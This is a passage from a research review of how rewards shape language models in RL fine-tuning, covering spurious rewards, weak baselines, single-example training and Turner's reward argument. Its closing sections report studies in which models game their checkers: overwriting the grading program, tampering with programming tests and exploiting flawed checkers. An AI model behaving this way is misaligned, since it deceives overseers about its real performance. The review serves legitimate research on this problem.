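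Mao and colleagues propose using random rewards to find out what a model could achieve with further training, which they call its reachability. OLMo-2 checkpoints from early in pretraining hardly improved even with correct rewards. Later, correct rewards worked but random ones still had little effect. From the start of mid-training, random rewards could also produce large gains. A checkpoint's current accuracy was a poor guide to its reachability. Two checkpoints that both started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards.

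They argue that a random reward contains no information about the right answers, so any improvement must come from what the model already has. They are right about the reward, but choosing the best of many runs by test score uses information about the right answers. Their formal definition of reachability avoids this problem because it averages a training procedure's results over its randomness. In the first experiment, the average results are much lower than those of the best runs.

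### Weak baselines and prompts

A gain depends on the starting score as well as the final one. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several RL papers with official figures and standardised evaluations. The first paper they discuss is *Spurious Rewards*. They argue that if RL improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the original model given a good prompt, such as one with a few worked examples.

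The untrained model's score depends heavily on the prompt. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by Shao and colleagues, reports that the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 19.4 points higher on MATH-500 with a prompt of lorem ipsum placeholder text than with the default prompt. If the default prompt scored 49.4%, as in the main experiments, the placeholder text brought the untrained model to about 68.8%. Training with random rewards brought the model to 70.8%, and training with true rewards brought it to 78.5%. Measured from 68.8% instead of 49.4%, the gain from random rewards shrinks from 21.4 points to about 2, while true rewards still add almost 10.

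Wu and colleagues found a similar effect with Qwen's chat template, the markers that format a prompt as a conversation. A base model hasn't learned to expect these markers, and they substantially lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy. When Wu and colleagues left out the template and had the model choose its most likely token at each step, it did about as well without RL training as the RL-trained versions. They conclude that much of the apparent gain from RL came from the model adapting to the template.

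Chen and colleagues also describe an objection from Oertell and colleagues, who attribute the reported gains to details of the algorithms and the evaluation. In Oertell and colleagues' experiments, random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse.

Weak baselines fit well with the code explanation. An untrained model with an unsuitable prompt uses its best method only some of the time, so almost anything that makes it use that method more often will raise its score. RL with random rewards can do this, but so can a different prompt, which takes much less compute. Weak baselines do less to explain why the two OLMo-2 checkpoints responded so differently to the same training.

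### What correct rewards add

Correct rewards produced the largest gain on MATH-500 and a clear advantage on AIME25, and they were the only rewards that reliably helped on the new arithmetic problems. None of the groups that studied these effects claims that correct rewards are useless.

True rewards also changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B differently from random rewards. After 150 steps with random rewards, the model used code on 82% of the MATH-500 problems and scored 65.0%. After 150 steps with true rewards, it used code on only 47% and scored 78.2%. The largest part of the gain from true rewards came from 103 problems that the model answered in words both before and after training, where its correct answers rose from 29 to 91. Increased code use can't explain that rise, but some of it could be recall, since MATH-500 is contaminated.

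Experiments with partly wrong rewards show how much accuracy matters. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of errors in the programs and models that check answers. If a checker accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of right ones, the average difference in reward between a right answer and a wrong one is

J = 1 − a − b

A perfect checker has J = 1. If it gives the opposite verdict 40% of the time, J falls to 0.2, and a checker that decides by coin toss has J = 0. The theory predicts that learning slows as J falls towards zero, and that on average there is no learning when J is zero.

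The survey describes a study by Lv and colleagues that tested this on Qwen2.5-7B by reversing the rewards for some of the questions. With no reversals, the model's MATH-500 score rose from 4.8% to 75.9%. With 40% reversed, it still reached 72.0%, but with 50% reversed the model learned nothing. Llama-3.1-8B's training collapsed with only 30% reversed. The result at 50% differs from the finding by Shao and colleagues that random rewards improved Qwen2.5-7B. The cause of the disagreement is unclear because the two studies used different RL algorithms and reported very different starting scores for the model (4.8% and 41.6%).

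Labels that are meant to be wrong can also be correct. Gupta and Joshi report that when Zhu and colleagues (not the group behind proximal SFT) used a model's supposedly wrong answers as labels, 16.4% of them were right. Either the original answer key was incomplete or the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent answer. When all the labels were wrong, the model finished 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than with correct ones. The corresponding difference in Shao and colleagues' experiment was 5.0 points.

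Shao and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both recommend testing RL methods on several model families, and Wu and colleagues also recommend using problems that the models can't have seen. These recommendations also apply to comparisons between RL and SFT. If RL beats SFT on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the base model, repeating the RL run with random rewards would show how much of RL's gain depends on correct rewards.

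## What a reward predicts about the trained model

People often describe a trained model by its reward. A developer rewards correct answers in mathematics, the model's score rises, and people conclude that it has learned mathematical reasoning. The gains from random rewards show that a score can rise even if the reward measures nothing. With an accurate checker, the conclusion still depends on three premises:

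- The model tries the intended behaviour during training. RL can't reinforce what the model never samples.
- Nothing easier earns the same reward. If a guess or a loophole does as well on the training problems, the reward gives no advantage to reasoning.
- The algorithm has no other effect. In practice, clipping, KL penalties and other terms in the loss also change the model.

### Two models with the same reward

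Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained two base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with identical RL on the number game Countdown. They used PPO for 250 steps, sampling four rollouts per problem. Both started with similarly low scores. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate. Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

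To look for the cause, the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to count four habits in what the models wrote before training: verification (checking a result), backtracking (dropping an approach that isn't working), setting subgoals, and backward chaining (working back from the target). Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama. Even Llama-3.1-70B, which is over twenty times larger, rarely backtracked.

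To test whether these habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues gave the models a small amount of SFT before RL, which they call priming. Anthropic's Claude-3.5-Sonnet wrote the example solutions, instructed to display particular habits. After priming with examples that included backtracking, Llama improved about as much during RL as Qwen had. One control dataset had no reasoning, and the other had placeholder tokens in its place. After priming with these, Llama reached only 30% to 35%, so longer answers alone did not help.

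Llama did equally well when every priming solution was wrong, as long as they showed the right habits. RL could presumably correct the answers, because wrong ones earned less reward, but it could not easily teach a habit the model never showed.

The reward's effect on one habit also depended on which others the model had, so it could not be predicted from the reward alone. When priming taught the model all four habits, RL strengthened verification and backtracking and weakened the other two. When priming taught only backtracking and either one of those two, that one survived RL.

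A further experiment used no Countdown examples. The researchers trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical web pages, choosing pages with either many of the habits or few. After RL, only the version trained on pages with many habits matched Qwen. Imitation of Qwen's style can't explain the difference between the two versions, because Qwen-2.5-32B rewrote both sets of pages in the same format.

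These interventions are good evidence that the habits help RL succeed at Countdown. They are weaker evidence that such habits are necessary in general, because the study used RL on only one game, where searching for a solution is especially useful. The explanation is also incomplete, because Mao and colleagues later found that two checkpoints responded differently to identical rollouts. The starting model therefore affects more than which behaviours RL can reinforce.

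### Training on one problem

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem, which was to find the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail. Each GRPO step used 128 copies of the problem, with eight rollouts per copy. The table gives percentage scores, and the average is over six mathematics benchmarks.

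| Training | MATH500 | Minerva | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 8.1 | 17.6 |
| None, with the solved problem in the prompt | 59.0 | 19.9 | 25.5 |
| One problem, reward for any readable answer | 65.4 | 22.1 | 29.2 |
| One problem, reward for the listed answer | 72.8 | 29.8 | 35.0 |
| 1,209 problems, reward for the listed answer | 73.6 | 32.4 | 35.9 |

Training on one problem worked almost as well as training on 1,209. However, rewarding any answer the checker could read produced 80% of the gain on MATH500 and two thirds of the average gain. Before training, the model put its answer in the required box on about 60% of the MATH500 problems, and roughly 40% of its responses ended in repetition. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from finishing answers properly. The rest, 7.4 points on MATH500 and 7.7 on Minerva, depended on rewarding a particular answer.

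That answer was slightly wrong. The dataset gives 12.8, but the correct value is about 12.7, which the model gave in 58% of samples before training. Wang and colleagues tried several target answers and reported each run's best MATH500 score. Training towards 12.8 gave 74.8%, and training towards 12.7 gave 73.4%. Training towards 4, a wrong answer that the model could learn to give, gave only 57.0%. When the target was a huge number that the model never guessed, it earned no reward and scored 64.4%, so rewarding a clearly wrong answer was worse than giving no reward.

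By step 100, the model was solving the sail problem almost every time, but its average test score rose another 3.4 points by step 1,540. By step 1,860, it was answering the sail problem with a correct calculation surrounded by multilingual gibberish. Its answers to test problems were still readable, and it scored 74% on MATH500. Clear reasoning and gibberish earned the same reward on the training problem, so the reward could not predict which would appear on other problems.

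Two training runs with nearly the same average in mathematics had opposite effects on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The untrained model scored 48.0%. Training on a single geometry problem raised this to 55.8%, while training on the 1,209 problems lowered it to 42.2%. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that a single mathematics problem can also improve a model in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a specially written problem combining several subjects worked better still.

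The single-problem results depend heavily on the model. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained only 1.5 points on average from training on the sail problem and 2.3 from training on all 1,209 problems, and Shao and colleagues found that single-example training often failed outside the Qwen family. Gupta and Joshi warn that contamination could undermine every result for Qwen2.5-Math models on MATH-500 and AIME 2024. Contamination is less likely to explain the gains on Minerva, because a larger model in the same family could complete almost none of its questions from memory.

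### Effects of the algorithm itself

Wang and colleagues also gave the model a small bonus for high entropy. Twenty steps of training with this bonus and no reward raised the MATH500 score from 36.0% to 63.4%. They suspect that this gain came from better formatting. Further training soon reduced the score to zero because the output became random.

The bonus also explains how the model could keep learning from a problem it had already solved. GRPO makes no update when every rollout is right, but the bonus kept the model's outputs varied enough to include occasional mistakes, and each mistake led to another update. Without the bonus, test scores improved little after step 150.

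It may account for the gibberish too. Adding an entropy bonus of strength α to an objective with a KL penalty of strength β changes the reweighting formula to

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(β/(α + β)) × exp(reward / (α + β))

The study set both strengths to 0.001, so the exponent is 1/2. If two answers earn the same reward and the starting model gives one 10,000 times as often as the other, the trained model gives it only 100 times as often. There are far more ways to surround a right answer with nonsense than to explain it clearly, so reducing these ratios could make nonsense common. The formula is only a rough guide, because it assumes perfect training and because the study's bonus averages entropy over tokens.

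### Turner's argument about reward

The idea that a model learns what its reward measures has a stronger form, in which the model comes to pursue reward itself. Alex Turner argued against the stronger form in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it gets a lot of reward and, when it can either get reward or complete the task but not both, reliably chooses the reward. For example, a reward optimiser that is rewarded for eating pizza would rather have the reward than the pizza.

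Turner argues that reward shapes what a model learns but is not necessarily the model's goal. Rewarding an action strengthens the computation that produced it. If an agent is rewarded for finding pizza by following the smell, training strengthens its tendency to follow the smell, and the agent need not represent reward at all. The policy gradient works this way, since in ordinary GRPO the reward only weights the updates and the model never receives it as input.

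Turner also makes the stronger prediction that agents trained with deep RL will not come to value reward primarily and for its own sake. The mechanism alone doesn't establish this. If a model can infer how its trainers score answers, planning to get a high score may be the computation that earns the most reward, and training would then strengthen that planning.

Critics object that the title of Turner's essay blurs the training algorithm, which does optimise reward, with the trained model, which may or may not. Others note that some systems plan by searching for actions with high predicted reward, so reward is their target by design. In a note added in 2023, Turner limited the essay to methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, which do not plan with a model of their environment. Some critics argue that current language models do pursue reward, and that this is why they exploit flaws in their tests.

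*two notions of a goal* replies to Turner by distinguishing the states an agent tries to bring about from the measure of success that shapes it in training. After training ends, only the agent's target states guide its actions. If the agent keeps learning, it pursues those states while the measure of success continues to shape it. This distinction clarifies the disagreement but doesn't identify which target states a given model has acquired.

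### Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) note in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the best policy under plain RL gives only the highest-scoring answers. If one answer scores highest, a perfectly trained model would give it every time, even if others score nearly as well. A KL penalty prevents this, because the best policy is then the starting model reweighted to favour higher-scoring answers.

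Korbak and colleagues interpret the reweighting formula as Bayes' rule, which updates a prior belief using evidence. The starting model is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and a weaker penalty gives the evidence more weight. In the earlier example, with a penalty strength of 0.1, the probability of a right answer rose from 2% to 99.8%. With a strength of 1, it would rise only to about 5%.

Under this reading, a habit that was common before training should remain more common than equally successful alternatives, a difference that the reward alone does not predict.

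Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that RL is a poor framework for fine-tuning. Their reasons are that RL degenerates without the penalty, and that some methods that bring the model close to a target distribution without RL work about as well as RL with the penalty. The recent experiments on reasoning weaken the first reason. Shenfeld and colleagues trained without a penalty, and RL still caused little forgetting. A right-or-wrong reward also gives the top score to every correct solution, so maximising it does not require a model to settle on one.

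The Bayesian reading describes the end point of perfect training. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof, which shows only that the best policy and the Bayesian posterior are the same. Real training may stop far from that policy. In the Countdown experiment, a strong enough reward should in theory have made Llama solve nearly every problem that has a solution, but it stalled at about 30%.

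*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) objects that, in practice, explicit KL penalties often change little compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance. At the same distance, a penalty can raise the model's score from a reward model without making its outputs closer to what people want. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that their account doesn't explain why reward in RLHF rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, and that it gives little guidance on choosing training settings.

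### When the reward matters more

These results come largely from short training on familiar tasks, where a model can gain a lot by finishing its answers or using a method it already knows. Once these gains run out, the model can improve only by learning what distinguishes better-rewarded answers from worse ones, so the reward should matter more in longer training and on harder tasks.

Several results support this. On the newly generated arithmetic problems in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, only correct rewards gave reliable gains. Sun and colleagues needed rewards tied to success to train a model to solve nearly all of a set of invented puzzles that it had never solved before. Even in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, where much of the gain came from formatting, wrong labels lowered the score. When the model was trained on 1,209 problems, its MATH500 score fell from 73.6% with the original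 labels to 71.8% with 60% of them wrong and 67.8% with 90% wrong.

The strongest evidence that rewards shape behaviour comes from models that learn to exploit flaws in their checkers. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Helff and colleagues (2026) with logic puzzles that ask for a general rule. The checker tested only whether an answer labelled the given examples correctly, so a model could score well by listing the labels without finding a rule. After about step 250 of RL, performance on the real task stopped improving while the checker's reward kept rising. By step 500, the two differed by 3.5 points on a scale of 10. A stricter checker kept the difference near zero, which is good evidence that the flaw in the original checker caused the gap.

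Gupta and Joshi also describe a study by Egashira and colleagues (2026), who added flaws to a checker for arithmetic problems. The model's accuracy reached 85.6% with an accurate checker. Accuracy fell to 0.6% when the checker also accepted any answer containing the word "python", and levelled off at 64.3% when it accepted answers opening with "Certainly" instead. The model did not exploit a flaw that worked only half the time.

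The damage depended on how much a trigger increased the reward and how often the model used it before training, so a developer would need to know both the checker and the starting model to predict the result. A model does not always learn to exploit a flaw in its checker. In a study by C. Zhang (2026), incomplete programming tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on new problems hardly changed, and wrongly accepted programs did not become more common over 800 steps.

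Exploitation can also appear late. Wu and Tang (2026) let models overwrite the program that graded them. According to Gupta and Joshi, early attempts failed and the models gave up, but later attempts succeeded. Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, ended up exploiting the grader in 99.9% of its answers and solving only 1.2% of the problems. A developer who tested it between the early and later attempts could have concluded that it had learned not to cheat.

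These experiments support the view that reward strongly influences the trained model, but they undermine the original inference. In training, the models learned what the checkers accepted, which differed from what the developers wanted to measure.

They do not settle the dispute over Turner's essay. A model that writes "python" in every answer may be pursuing reward, or may only have a habit that training strengthened. Researchers could test this by removing the old flaw and telling the model about a new one, without training it further. A model that pursues reward should start exploiting the new flaw, while one with only a habit should keep writing "python".

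### Low loss in supervised fine-tuning

The corresponding inference for SFT, that a model with low loss on worked examples has learned the method they demonstrate, can be wrong because memorising the solutions would also lower the loss. Low loss on new examples makes pure memorisation less likely, but a model can still rely on something that never varies in the data, as the frozen-prompt experiments showed.

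Loss can also fail to show a behaviour that later becomes important. In experiments by Khalifa and colleagues (2026), which Gupta and Joshi describe, models could pass programming tests by tampering with them. Two of eight models learned to do this through RL alone. In another experiment, the researchers ran SFT before RL, using another model's solutions, only 1.2% of which involved tampering. Two of six models, both from the Qwen family, then began tampering within 100 RL steps, and their performance on the real task collapsed. At its peak, tampering appeared in 80% to 90% of rollouts.

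The SFT loss would have given almost no warning. Suppose two models are identical except that one tampers 1.2% of the time, as often as the examples do, and the other only 0.1% of the time. Their average losses would differ by just 0.019 per solution, or about 0.00004 per token in a 500-token solution. That difference is too small to see on an ordinary loss curve, but RL could greatly amplify the tampering.

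The starting model matters here too. The other four models, including Llama-3.1-8B, tampered little or not at all after SFT on the same kind of data. Mao and colleagues also ran an SFT analysis of their OLMo checkpoints with the numbers masked, and the checkpoints ranked in a similar order to the RL experiments. This suggests that some of what makes a model responsive to training does not depend on whether the method is SFT or RL.
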